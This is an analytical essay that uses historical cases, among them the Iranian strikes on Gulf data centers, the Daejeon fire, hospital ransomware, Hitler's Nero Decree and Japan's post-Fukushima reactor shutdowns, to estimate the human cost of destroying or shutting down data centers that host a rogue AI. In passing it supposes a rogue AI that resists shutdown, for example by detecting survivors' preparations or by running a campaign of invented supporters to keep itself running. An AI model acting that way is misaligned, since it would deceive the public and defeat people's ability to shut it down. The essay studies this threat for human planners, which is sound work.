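In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, but most customers had set up elsewhere using backups or data they could still access. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion that year, yet after six months it had not restored a handful of buildings, though continued fighting probably made this harder.

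Bahrain's government had moved most of its computing to the cloud before the country's AWS region went down for months. The country kept functioning, presumably because much of that work now runs abroad. Amazon said during the disruption that a large number of customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. No deaths from computer outages appear in press coverage of the strikes, though such deaths would be easy to miss during a war.

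The UAE is revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, after Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the government is replacing the campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This should protect the computers from Iran, but it would also protect a rogue AI running on them, since survivors would have to find and hit more places.

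Iran's strikes show what people lose when a data center burns, but they are not evidence of whether a government would destroy computers that its own hospitals need, because Iran did not depend on anything it hit. Iran also threatened the Stargate AI site in Abu Dhabi in April and then did not attack it, but its reason was not that Iranians depended on the site.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea lost a government data center in peacetime on 26 September 2025. A lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon. The Korea Times (2025) reports that firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out completely and 647 systems stopped. Of these, 436 served the public, including the main government portal, the online post office and welfare platforms, and 211 were internal. *South Korea's govt data-center fire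 destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) reports that the fire also disrupted the emergency call service and public warning systems.

Officials stopped most of these systems themselves. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reports that the fire directly damaged 96 and that staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution. Like the players in RAND's exercises, they tried to save services that people needed by disconnecting them. The decision is weak evidence about whether people would spare an enemy they depend on, because the threat here was a fire. But it shows that officials accepted a nationwide disruption within hours to prevent a worse one.

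Restarting the undamaged systems was slow because staff first had to get the cooling working and clean dust out of the equipment. A week later they had restored only 110 systems, so at least 441 of the undamaged ones were still off. If an attack left survivors short of technicians or cooling equipment, they might likewise wait weeks to get services back from a data center they had switched off, even if its computers were undamaged.

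Asia Business Daily followed the restoration in *We Will Accelerate Recovery*, *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire* and *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*. The total rises in the second row because officials revised their count of affected systems.

| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Total affected | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 110 | 647 | 17% |
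| 11 October | 238 | 709 | 34% |
| 24 October | 481 | 709 | 68% |

Staff restored the most important systems sooner. By 24 October they had restored 34 of the 40 systems in the top grade, or 85 percent, compared with 62 percent of those in the lowest grade. K depends heavily on which systems are restored first, because a country that has its ambulance dispatch back can wait a long time for its document archive.

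Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which stored officials' work files, and the government lost 858 terabytes of those files. Backups preserve data but don't replace the computers needed to run the services. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that none of the 96 systems had server disaster recovery, meaning standby machines ready to take over. People waited weeks for the services even though the government had most of the data.

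South Korea's system for collecting reports of infectious disease was among those that stopped, and it stayed offline until 28 October. The country's disease control agency told doctors to report the most dangerous diseases to a telephone hotline, and within a day it had built simple online forms for the less urgent ones. Clinics sent cases to local health centers by phone or fax, and staff there typed in the essentials. When the official system returned, the agency compared the records for about 20 diseases. The improvised forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 in the official records.

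This fallback was impressive, and survivors of an engineered plague would need exactly this service. But the agency built its forms on Naver and Google, commercial companies whose data centers were working normally. If those had failed too, only the hotline and the fax machines would have helped. The agency's staff were also healthy, and they were tracking chickenpox rather than a disease that was killing their colleagues.

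### A software fault in Virginia

Software faults can stop more services than a bomb, though usually for less time. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services data centers in northern Virginia disrupted apps, banks and government websites in many countries for about 15 hours. Amazon traced it to a timing error between automated programs, which left an important database service without a working network address. The buildings were undamaged, and Amazon's explanation did not involve AI.

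The Virginia outage also affected customers who thought their services ran elsewhere. British banks and the British tax authority had trouble because parts of AWS's worldwide service relied on that region. In Bahrain, iGA (2025) reported on 23 October that a global cloud disruption had affected a few government systems, and announced the same day that all of them were working again. By contrast, Fortune found that the physical strikes in the Gulf caused only localized disruption. A strike on an obscure building could still do a lot of harm far away if other regions have a hidden dependence on it, which operators may not discover until the building is destroyed.

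Reports of the Gulf strikes, the Daejeon fire and the Virginia outage do not mention anyone losing an essential service because an AI model had stopped working. People lost databases, logins and networks. A rogue AI might use the same systems, but it would not be the one providing them.

### Hospitals working on paper

Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's computers until someone pays, affects a hospital roughly as losing its data center would. Hospitals have been attacked often enough for researchers to estimate the resulting deaths. In *Hacked to Death?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched a list of attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. They concentrated on patients already in the hospital when an attack began, since they had not chosen the hospital knowing its computers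 were down.

Normally, about three in every hundred Medicare patients in a hospital die there. During an attack, about four did. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the whole period. Attacked hospitals took in about a fifth fewer patients in the first week and were back to normal within about three weeks. The estimate is based on few deaths, so the true increase could be much larger or smaller, but it is the closest thing to a direct measurement of K.

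In May 2021 ransomware crippled Scripps Health, a hospital group in San Diego, for about four weeks, and patients went to other hospitals instead. Dameff and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2023) compared 19,857 visits from before, during and after the disruption at two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. During the disruption, ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35 percent, the median wait rose by 48 percent, and more than twice as many people left without seeing a doctor. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. Stroke patients need treatment within hours, and they got it because another hospital with working computers was a short drive away.

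Hospitals can keep going on paper for weeks, but with difficulty. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for about a month after an attack in October 2020. The phones failed as well, and its president later told Congress that staff had bought up the walkie-talkies at a local electronics store. Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems in May 2021 to contain an attack, and clinicians across the country went back to pen and paper. The criminals handed over the decryption key within a week without being paid, which survivors could not count on a rogue AI to do. Even with the key, the health service needed until September to recover all its servers.

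In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning hospital networks over the internet, compared which services they could reach before, during and after the failure. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, they reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. More than 200 of the failed services, such as patient records and monitoring, dealt directly with patient care. About 58 percent of the services returned within six hours, and about 8 percent took more than two days.

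CrowdStrike called the study junk science and objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks ran its software. The researchers also could not see services hidden from the internet and did not measure deaths. Still, the pattern is plausible. A third of hospitals had trouble on the same morning, and most of it was over by the evening. Rebuilding a data center takes far longer. The failure disrupted transport for longer than it did hospitals. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its system for matching crews to aircraft could not catch up.

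### How large K might be

The hospital studies allow a rough estimate of deaths. Americans have about 34 million hospital stays a year, or ten for every hundred people. At that rate, four billion survivors would have 400 million. If the computers stayed off for the whole year, one extra death for every hundred stays would mean four million deaths. That is a tenth of the smallest break-even figure in the earlier model, which is for the case where survivors fear a second attack only slightly and a strike does little to prevent it.

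The figure of four million is too high in some respects. Medicare patients are older and frailer than most people. Much of the world also uses hospitals less than Americans do, and its hospitals rely less on computers. But the figure covers only hospitals, and the losses in the Gulf and South Korea do not seem to have cut off water, food or electricity. If a strike took down the grid as well, hospital deaths might be a small part of the total, which these cases would then do little to predict.

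Nearly everyone in these cases also recovered with help from places that still worked. Careem moved to other data centers, the Korean disease agency borrowed Google's, and San Diego's stroke patients went to another hospital. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) notes that the United States copes with disasters by sending people and supplies from unaffected regions, and that an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once. It recommends low-technology fallbacks that do not need the internet. After a global catastrophe, the neighboring hospital would be full or have no staff, and the loss of the thousandth data center would kill far more people than the loss of the first, because its customers would have no working data center to move to.

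So K should be small for a strike on a few sites and rise steeply as survivors destroy a larger share of the world's computers. Survivors could keep K lower by copying hospital records to safe sites before attacking, since Gulf customers with remote backups did much better than those without. A few days might be enough to copy the most important records, although an AI monitoring the network would detect the copying and could infer the reason. Survivors would also have to assume that they could not replace lost hardware. Amazon could not restore its Bahrain region in six months even with the world's factories running, and a devastated country would be unlikely to do better.

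If a company can restart its services in Frankfurt two days after losing a data center in Dubai, a rogue AI with copies abroad might recover as quickly. Good backups lower K, but they also lower s, the share of the danger that a strike removes. The two effects differ in size because a bank's database can run on almost any ordinary server, while a powerful AI model needs scarce chips with heavy power and cooling. If survivors destroyed the specialized AI sites first, the banks' systems could move to many more places than the AI could.

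## German industry from 1944 to 1951

At the end of the Second World War, people had to choose whether to destroy things they would need. Neither Iran's bombing of data centers nor the Daejeon fire involved that choice, because Iran did not need the data centers and the fire was not deliberate. In March 1945 Hitler ordered Germans to wreck their own country's infrastructure, and most of them did not do it. The victorious Allies then planned to remove much of Germany's heavy industry so that it could not make war again, but they gave up most of that plan within a few years. Both decisions seem to support the idea that people spare what they depend on, although the same Allies had spent the war bombing German industry, along with French railways that their own armies would need within months.

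### Hitler's order to destroy Germany's infrastructure

By mid-March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that the economy could hold out for at most another four to eight weeks, and asked him to concentrate on helping the population survive. Hitler responded on 19 March with an order to destroy Germany's infrastructure, which historians call the Nero Decree. According to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, it covered all production, communication and transport facilities, including railroads, bridges, docks, public utilities, factories and mines. Hitler gave the job to military commanders and to the Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional bosses. He told Speer not to worry about what Germans would need even for bare survival.

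The decree also ruled out disabling plants instead of demolishing them. Managers near the front had been doing this since the autumn of 1944 by removing parts that they could put back later. Speer had won Hitler's approval for this by arguing that Germany would soon recapture the territory and want its factories. In the decree, Hitler called that idea a mistake. In the terms used here for AI, he was replacing a shutdown with a strike. By the end of March, however, Speer had persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of carrying out the order, and he used that authority to prevent most of the demolition.

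Others had disobeyed without waiting for Speer. Kroker (1992), in *Zur Entwicklung des Ruhrkohlenbergbaus zwischen 1945 und 1980*, reports that mine directors in the Ruhr, the coal and steel region of western Germany, consistently ignored Hitler's order to destroy their pits. Kroker dates that order to 1944 and says Speer tolerated the disobedience. The directors had obvious reasons to disobey, since the war was lost and their companies' future depended on the mines. Officials who expected the Allies to capture them by May also had reason to want something to say in their own favor. The National WWII Museum quotes the historian Ian Kershaw as calling the failure to carry out the decree "the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to wane".

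It is hard to say how much destruction the decree caused, because retreating armies blow up bridges anyway. Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"* illustrates the decree with a photograph of the wrecked Rhine bridge at Bonn, but German troops had blown up that bridge on 8 March, eleven days before Hitler issued the decree. The army went on demolishing bridges afterwards. Most mines and factories survived. Kroker writes that the mines' surface buildings were badly damaged but that most pits were less damaged than they first looked. Economic historians generally estimate that West German industry had more plant and machinery in 1945 than in 1936, even after years of bombing.

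The surviving mines produced little coal at first. In June 1945 the Ruhr mined about 109,000 tons per working day, roughly a quarter of the 425,000 tons it had mined in 1939. Foreign and forced laborers had made up more than 40 percent of the workforce, and the war had destroyed or badly damaged over three-quarters of the miners' homes. The region's coking plants, which turn coal into fuel for making steel, had all stopped by mid-April. Farrenkopf (1998) says they stopped because their workers were drafted into a last-ditch militia, the area was ordered to evacuate, and Allied troops arrived.

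### How far to believe Speer

Much of the popular version of this story comes from Speer himself, who had strong reasons to embellish it. The Allies tried him at Nuremberg for his part in a vast system of slave labor. In the testimony published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project (1946), his defense asked him about a plan he said he had made in February 1945 to kill Hitler with poison gas. The court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. After his release in 1966, he published memoirs that sold hundreds of thousands of copies. According to *Rechtfertigung und Entlastung*, Trommer's study of his postwar reputation, many West Germans came to believe that their economic success would have been unthinkable without him. Trommer adds that later research showed Speer had exaggerated his "resistance".

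The documents show that Speer wanted to save the factories and keep fighting. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten memorandum about holding those two rivers, which Speer wrote on 18 March, the day before the decree. Speer also claimed that he went to Hitler's bunker in April and confessed to disobeying the order, a story the historian Richard Evans has called "pure invention". He had made misleading claims before. Adam Tooze's economic history *The Wages of Destruction* describes how Speer's ministry took credit for a surge in aircraft production in 1944 that depended heavily on workers and engines the Air Ministry had arranged the year before. Allied interrogators believed the ministry's version.

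Some historians still give Speer some of the credit for the plants' survival. A summary by CASSIS (2025), a research center at the University of Bonn, says an article by Ulrich Schlie shows how Speer and others tried to limit the damage. That modest claim seems safe, since Hitler put Speer in charge of the demolitions and most of them did not happen. But Speer could not have saved hundreds of plants from Berlin if the people at those plants had been determined to destroy them.

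Leaders of a devastated country might therefore order a strike and find that their subordinates would not carry it out. The risk of refusal grows with the number of subordinates they need. Hitler needed thousands of people to wreck Germany's industry, and most of them lived nearby and would have lost their livelihoods. A government could bomb forty data centers with a few aircrews who lived hundreds of miles away, but to switch them off or isolate them, it would probably need the engineers who worked there. Refusal is thus a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than to bombing, even though a shutdown would do much less harm. A government that did not trust its engineers might bomb the data centers instead.

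The people who refused to destroy the mines in 1945 also had an easy decision. Destroying them could not have saved Germany, so in the earlier model s was close to zero and almost any K was too high. Ruhr managers expected a British or American occupation, and most had good reason to think they would survive it. The Soviet government had faced a far worse prospect in 1941, when the German invaders meant to kill or enslave much of its population. That August, Soviet forces blew up the large hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper, which Soviet industry badly needed, and drowned people downstream. Survivors who expected a second AI attack to kill everyone would be in a position closer to the Soviet government's than to the Ruhr managers'.

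### The victors' plans for German industry

In 1944, Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed stripping the Ruhr of its industry and leaving it too weak to industrialize again in the foreseeable future. That September in Quebec, Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a version of the plan under which Germany would live mainly by farming. Roosevelt backed away after the plan leaked to the newspapers, and the United States never adopted it.

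Morgenthau's influence survived in JCS 1067, the directive of April 1945 to the commander of the American occupation. According to the summary accompanying the German text in German History in Documents and Images' *Direktive an den Oberbefehlshaber der US-Besatzungstruppen in Deutschland (JCS 1067)* (1945), the United States did not want Germany's economy to revive beyond what the occupying troops needed and what the population needed to live. Living standards in the American zone were not to exceed those in neighboring countries. But Morgenthau's opponents in the War Department had left loopholes that gave the military governor a lot of discretion.

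The other victors had their own reasons to weaken the Ruhr. *Operation Marriage*, a study of the region after the war, describes French demands to separate it from Germany and a Soviet proposal to secure reparations by having all four occupying powers control it. Britain, whose troops held the Ruhr, had no special plan for it but wanted "drastic industrial disarmament" of Germany as a whole. Some of its officers were blunter. When Colonel Douglas Fowles took control of the Krupp steel and arms company in November 1945, he announced that he meant to destroy it, according to *Retardierende Geschichte, 1943/44–1961*, part of a history of the firm.

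In 1946 the four powers agreed on limits for each industry. They allowed Germany to make about a quarter as much steel as before the war, and listed the factories that they would dismantle, either as reparations or because Germany would no longer need them. Britain had argued for a higher steel limit. Later agreements raised the limit and shortened the list:

| Date | Measure | Steel allowed per year | Plants to remove |
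|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Morgenthau Plan (never adopted) | None in the Ruhr | All industry in the Ruhr |
| March 1946 | Four-power plan for Germany | 5.8 million tons | About 1,500 |
| August to October 1947 | British and American plan for their two zones | 10.7 million tons | 682 |
| November 1949 | Agreement with the new West German government | 11.1 million tons | List cut again, after the Allies had spared 159 plants in April |

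In March 1947, between the second and third rows of the table, former US president Herbert Hoover reported on Germany to President Truman, who had sent him there. Hoover called the hope of turning Germany into a "pastoral state" an illusion. He argued that the country could not grow enough food for its people and needed industrial exports to pay for the rest, so the Allies could create such a state only by exterminating 25 million Germans or moving them elsewhere. Hoover was estimating something like K, and he reasoned much as William Graham later did when he guessed how many Americans could live without electricity. In July a new directive, JCS 1779, replaced JCS 1067 and stated that European prosperity depended on "a stable and productive Germany".

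The Allies had still carried out much of the program. By 1950 they had taken equipment from 706 plants in the three western zones and cut steelmaking capacity by 6.7 million tons. Dismantling ended by 1951. West Germany was already making more steel than the 1949 agreement allowed. In April 1951 it signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community with France, Italy and the Benelux countries. Alfried Krupp, whose company Fowles had promised to destroy, got his property back the same year.

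The Soviet Union dismantled a much larger share of industry in its zone. It had suffered more from Germany than the Western Allies had, and it didn't have to pay to feed the people of the Ruhr. But it too found that dismantled machinery was of limited use, and from 1946 it kept many large plants in place under Soviet ownership and took their products instead.

### Why the victors changed course

Europe needed German coal almost at once. At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the Allies declared that raising coal output was essential, but their own policies then made this harder. According to Kroker, they fixed the price of coal, withheld the export earnings that could have paid for investment, for a time banned some of the underground work that prepared new seams, and dismantled companies that supplied the mines with equipment. In 1946 the Ruhr produced 50.5 million tons, less than in 1900. Hungry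 miners skipped shifts to look for food in the countryside. An American charity sent food parcels, but miners got them only if they met production targets.

The plan was hard to carry out because the industries it tried to separate depended on one another. Planners wanted coal and feared steel, but miners needed steel props, rails and machines, and the people who made those needed electricity and houses. Survivors could find it just as hard to separate an AI's data centers from the services around them.

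The occupiers also had a financial reason to stop. Germans without factories could not earn the money to buy food, so the occupiers had to buy it for them. Hoover put the cost to American and British taxpayers of preventing starvation in their zones at nearly $600 million a year. Britain was almost bankrupt, and in July 1946 it began rationing bread at home, which it had not done during the war. Survivors who destroyed another country's data centers would not necessarily have the same incentive to stop, since they could leave its people to cope alone.

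Relations with the Soviet Union worsened in the same years. By 1947 American officials feared that hungry voters in France, Italy and Germany would turn to communism, and later they wanted German industry, and eventually German soldiers, on their side.

Historians disagree about which of these causes mattered most. In his 1976 book on the origins of the Marshall Plan, John Gimbel mainly emphasized the US Army's need to make Germany self-supporting and the difficulty of reconciling that with French demands. Melvyn Leffler, in his 1992 history of early Cold War strategy, gave more weight to the fear that the Soviet Union would benefit from Europe's poverty and draw Germany's resources into its camp. The two explanations largely overlap, because Leffler also treated economic recovery as a way to counter Soviet influence.

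The timing partly supports Gimbel. General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped reparations deliveries from new dismantling in his zone in May 1946, almost a year before Truman publicly committed the United States to containing communism. Clay was tired of paying for imports while other powers took goods out of Germany. The Western Allies were still dismantling German plants in 1948 and 1949, while the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin. If the Soviet threat had been the whole explanation, they would surely have stopped sooner. But the threat probably explains why they stopped so completely, and why they were later willing to let West Germany rearm.

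Germany became useful to the Western Allies once the Soviet Union was their new enemy, which is a worrying precedent for AI. After an AI attack, a government might spare a hostile system's data centers because it feared a rival state more than the AI and wanted the computers for itself. Its own people's need for the system's services might have little effect on the decision.

### An enemy that had already lost

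The Allies made these decisions after they had destroyed the German armed forces, arrested or driven out the government, and put their own troops in every city. They would have noticed if a spared factory had started making tanks. They also kept the means to reverse their decisions. They banned arms production, created an international authority to allocate the Ruhr's coal and steel, and kept soldiers in the country. The commitment problem that a rogue AI would face hardly arose, because the Allies did not have to rely on German promises.

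A rough calculation shows how much Germany's occupation and disarmament weakened the case for removing its industry. Suppose another world war would kill 75 million people, about as many as the last one, and that removing the industry would make such a war impossible. Suppose also that removing it would kill all 25 million people in Hoover's figure, which is the worst case, since he thought some might move. Removing the industry would then save lives on balance only if the chance of another war were otherwise above one in three. A pessimist might have put the chance that high in 1938, but hardly anyone could have in 1947, when Germany was occupied and had no army.

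An undefeated AI would be more like Germany in 1943, when it was still fighting, than in 1947, when it was under Allied occupation. Survivors could do what the Allies did only after capturing the data centers intact and removing every copy of the hostile model. That would spare the hardware but not the AI, and they might never be sure they had found every copy.

Even so, the change was fast. The war had killed tens of millions of people, but two years after it ended, the governments that had fought Germany were arguing for its recovery, despite hatred and the wish for revenge. This weakens the assumption that survivors would be too angry to keep anything connected with the attacker, though survivors who were still afraid might behave very differently.

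### Bombing what they would later need

During the war, the Allies showed much less concern for German industry. In "Big Week" in February 1944, American bombers attacked the major German aircraft factories for six days in a row. Tooze shows that production rose anyway, from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September, partly through brutal use of forced labor and partly because of earlier preparations. The Allies still kept attacking the factories, and their fighter escorts killed German pilots faster than Germany could replace them.

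Later raids on railways and canals did more damage because they cut factories off from their coal. Farrenkopf reports that Germany's colliery coking plants managed about 100,000 tons a day until the autumn of 1944, despite the bombing, but not after. The raids were an effective way to stop an economy, but the Allies then had to deal with the damage. When British and American troops occupied the Ruhr in the spring of 1945, they found the transport system in ruins, and Kroker counts transport among the coal industry's main problems into 1947.

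Better foresight probably would not have changed this. Nobody in London in 1944 would have accepted a longer war to make coal cheaper in 1946. But the Allies did not depend on the Ruhr at the time, because American factories and British mines supplied them. They would not need German coal until later, whereas patients who lost the AI that designed their treatment might die within days. The bombing is good evidence that people discount future needs when they are fighting a dangerous enemy, but much weaker evidence that they would ignore an immediate need.

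The attacks on French railways in the spring of 1944 are a closer parallel to the survivors' choice. Allied commanders planned to wreck rail yards and bridges across northern France and Belgium to stop German reinforcements from reaching Normandy after the landings. Many of the yards were in towns whose people the Allies had promised to liberate. Early British estimates put casualties in the tens of thousands. Churchill was appalled and tried to keep the number of French dead below 10,000. He appealed to Roosevelt, who refused in May to impose restrictions on the commanders from a distance. General Koenig, who represented the Free French forces in London, accepted the losses as the price of getting rid of the Germans. The raids killed more than 10,000 civilians.

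The Allies also knew that their own armies would soon need those railways. They shipped locomotives from the United States and trained railway troops to repair the lines, but this partial fallback was not enough. When the German front in Normandy collapsed in August, the Allied armies advanced faster than their supplies could follow. From 25 August the Americans had to run the Red Ball Express, a continuous convoy of thousands of trucks, to carry fuel and ammunition across France. Some American tanks still ran out of fuel at the end of the month, less than three months after the landings.

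Churchill's protests are an example of a leader hesitating to bomb something because of the people who would suffer, and they affected the choice of targets. But he was worried about French lives rather than the railways themselves, and the bombing went ahead. The Allies could also deny the railways to the Germans and still use them later, because engineers could rebuild a line once the Germans had left. Survivors of an AI attack could not count on replacing a data center's chips.

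## Japan's nuclear reactors after the 2011 disaster

An earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan in March 2011. Within fourteen months, the country had stopped using the reactors that had supplied nearly a third of its electricity, although it was already short of power. The Germans who ignored Hitler's demolition order did nearly the opposite, because they expected to need their mines and factories again.

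### From 54 reactors to none

Japan had 54 reactors, which produced 31 percent of its electricity in 2010, according to Physics Today's *Japan's moratorium on nuclear power has been costly* (2014). The government planned to raise the share to about half by 2030. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted. The earthquake also stopped other power stations, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lost about two-fifths of its generating capacity. For two weeks TEPCO cut power to districts around Tokyo in turn, for about three hours at a time. Western Japan could send little electricity because its grid runs at a different frequency, and the converters between the two grids could carry only about as much power as one large reactor produces.

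In May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked another company, Chubu Electric, to close its Hamaoka plant. Government seismologists had estimated an 87 percent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake there within 30 years. Kan had no legal power to order the closure, but the company agreed within three days.

Most other reactors shut down for inspections, which are required about every 13 months, rather than at anyone's request. After Fukushima, operators could not get agreement to restart them. The last running reactor stopped on 5 May 2012.

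The first test came that summer in Kansai, the region around Osaka. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) reports that Kansai got 51 percent of its electricity from nuclear power before the accident. The government predicted a shortfall of about 15 percent at the August peak. Osaka's mayor, Toru Hashimoto, had campaigned against restarting two reactors at the nearby Ohi plant, but at the end of May he accepted a restart for the summer. In June, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda, Kan's successor, told the country that Japanese society could not survive without nuclear power. Both reactors were running by late July.

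Kansai's dependence on nuclear power had led to the restart of two reactors at Ohi in less than three months. But peak demand that summer was about a tenth below the power company's forecast, and critics argued that the region could have managed without them. The two reactors stopped for inspection in September 2013. Japan then ran without nuclear power for almost two years, until August 2015, which Noda had said it could not do.

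### Who could keep a reactor off

A reactor needed several separate approvals to restart, and any one of these people or bodies could hold it up:

| Who | Power over a reactor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Could ask a company to stop, or withhold political approval for a restart | Kan and Hamaoka, 2011 |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority, founded in 2012 | Can refuse to approve a reactor | Rejected Tsuruga 2 in 2024 |
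| Governors and mayors | No veto in law, but companies wait for their consent | Niigata's governors withheld consent for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until 2025 |
| Courts | Can grant an injunction to residents | A court in Otsu stopped Takahama 3 in 2016; a higher court reversed this a year later |

Some of these people did not need the electricity. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, is in Niigata prefecture on the northwest coast, but TEPCO owns it and it supplies the Tokyo area. Homes in Niigata buy their power from a different company. Niigata's voters would bear much of the risk of an accident and lose little if the plant stayed off. Hashimoto's voters in Osaka, by contrast, faced a shortage, and he gave way within weeks. This supports the earlier point that dependence on a machine deters only the people who depend on it from shutting it down.

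The reactors also stayed off partly because keeping them off required no decision. Most had stopped for routine inspections, so no official had to order the country to give up 31 percent of its electricity. An official who wanted a restart had to take responsibility for it, and for any accident that followed. After an AI attack, doing nothing would leave the AI running. But if officials isolated suspect data centers in the first few days, as players in RAND's exercises wanted to do, someone would then have to sign an order to reconnect them.

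### Gas, old power stations and warmer offices

Japan replaced nuclear power mainly by burning more fuel in power stations it already had. Its companies imported liquefied natural gas and oil, and restarted old plants that they had retired or mothballed. Physics Today reports that gas imports rose by 24 percent between 2010 and 2012 and oil imports by 4 percent. The cost of generating electricity rose by $31 billion, or about $240 per person.

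People also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak demand by 15 percent or be fined, the first such order since the oil crisis of the 1970s. Carmakers worked at weekends and closed on Thursdays and Fridays. Peak demand in TEPCO's area fell by 18 percent from the year before.

Households did not have to save electricity, but the government pressed them hard to do so. It told people to use fans where they could, and otherwise to set air conditioners at 28°C. In a Tokyo-area survey cited by He and Tanaka, 71 percent of respondents said they had chosen a warmer setting. The government also held electricity prices down because it feared a public backlash, and the power companies had to negotiate for about two years to raise the regulated part. Eight of the ten main companies eventually raised their prices,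 and the average price rose by 5 to 6 percent a year.

### Deaths in cold and hot weather

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because electricity cost more. Regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power had to replace more of it with fuel, so prices rose further there, by as much as 38 percent. The three economists used these differences to work out how much less electricity people used when the price went up, and how many more of them then died in very cold weather. (Cold strains the heart and lungs, and people who are worried about their bills heat their homes less.)

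They put the toll at a minimum of 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. If people elsewhere reacted the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. They compared the deaths with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 from radiation. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they suggest that the decision to stop nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

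The comparison is less certain than the estimate. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, though not all of them were people fleeing radiation. That is more than the figure for the 21 cities but less than the national one. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fukushima Death Toll Projections Based on Junk Science* argues that the radiation projection is far too high and calls the research behind it "worse than useless". The institute favors nuclear power, but if it is right, the accident killed fewer people than projected and the economists' comparison becomes stronger. Oil was also expensive worldwide in those years, so electricity prices would have risen somewhat even with the reactors running. Comparing regions removes only part of this problem.

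He and Tanaka object that prices explain only about 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, so they studied the whole savings campaign instead. The government set higher savings targets for regions that had lost more nuclear power, and He and Tanaka tested whether extreme temperatures became more deadly where the targets were higher. They estimate that the campaign caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, nearly all among people over 65. Hot weather was the main danger. On days averaging above 30°C, ambulance calls for heatstroke were about 50 percent higher than they would have been without the campaign. On He and Tanaka's figures, days averaging between 25 and 30°C caused about seven times as many deaths as those hotter days, because they are much more common.

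The two teams disagree about summer. Neidell and colleagues found no effect from prices in that season, and He and Tanaka think this is because people turned off their air conditioners out of duty rather than to save money. That is plausible, but the deaths that He and Tanaka estimate are only about 0.6 percent of all deaths in Japan, so some unnoticed difference between regions could have distorted their result. Neither team counted deaths from the extra air pollution.

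Even if the higher estimate is right, almost no one noticed the deaths from keeping the reactors off at the time, though the nuclear danger was on television every night. An old man's death in a hot apartment in August 2012 looked like any other heat-wave death, and economists took years to find the pattern. The case for sparing an AI rests partly on the deaths from a strike being easy to see. Survivors might not notice the deaths from losing a data center if people all around them were dying of an engineered disease.

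### Fear of a worse accident

The closures could save lives only by preventing another accident, so comparing them with the deaths at Fukushima is also the wrong way to judge whether they were worthwhile. In the earlier model, K is the number of deaths the closures caused, and the benefit is the chance of another accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

Suppose the price rises killed 4,600 people over four years, or 1,150 a year, and another accident would kill 2,300. The closures would then save lives on balance only if they prevented an accident with at least a 50 percent chance of happening each year. On He and Tanaka's figure, Japan would have to expect more than three such accidents a year, which no serious person did. If the next accident might kill 100,000 people, however, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 90 a year on the lower estimate and 1 in 13 on He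 and Tanaka's.

In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case for Prime Minister Naoto Kan in which everyone within 250 kilometers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, including the people of Tokyo, might have to leave. Kan later said that this changed his mind about nuclear power. Such an evacuation could have ruined the country without killing most of its people, a risk that a death toll doesn't measure.

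Many people also distrusted those who told them the reactors were safe. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, and until 2012 the nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the summer of 2011, Kyushu Electric asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and email a televised public meeting in support of a restart. The scheme was exposed and badly hurt the company. An AI that wanted survivors to keep it running could run a similar campaign much more skillfully, but survivors would have even more reason to suspect that its supporters, such as patients grateful for its help, were invented.

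Fear thus outweighed costs that people could have measured, even after the worst danger had passed. It is less clear that fear alone kept the reactors shut. The electricity shortage was bearable after the first summer, and when it looked unbearable in Kansai in 2012, reactors there were restarted.

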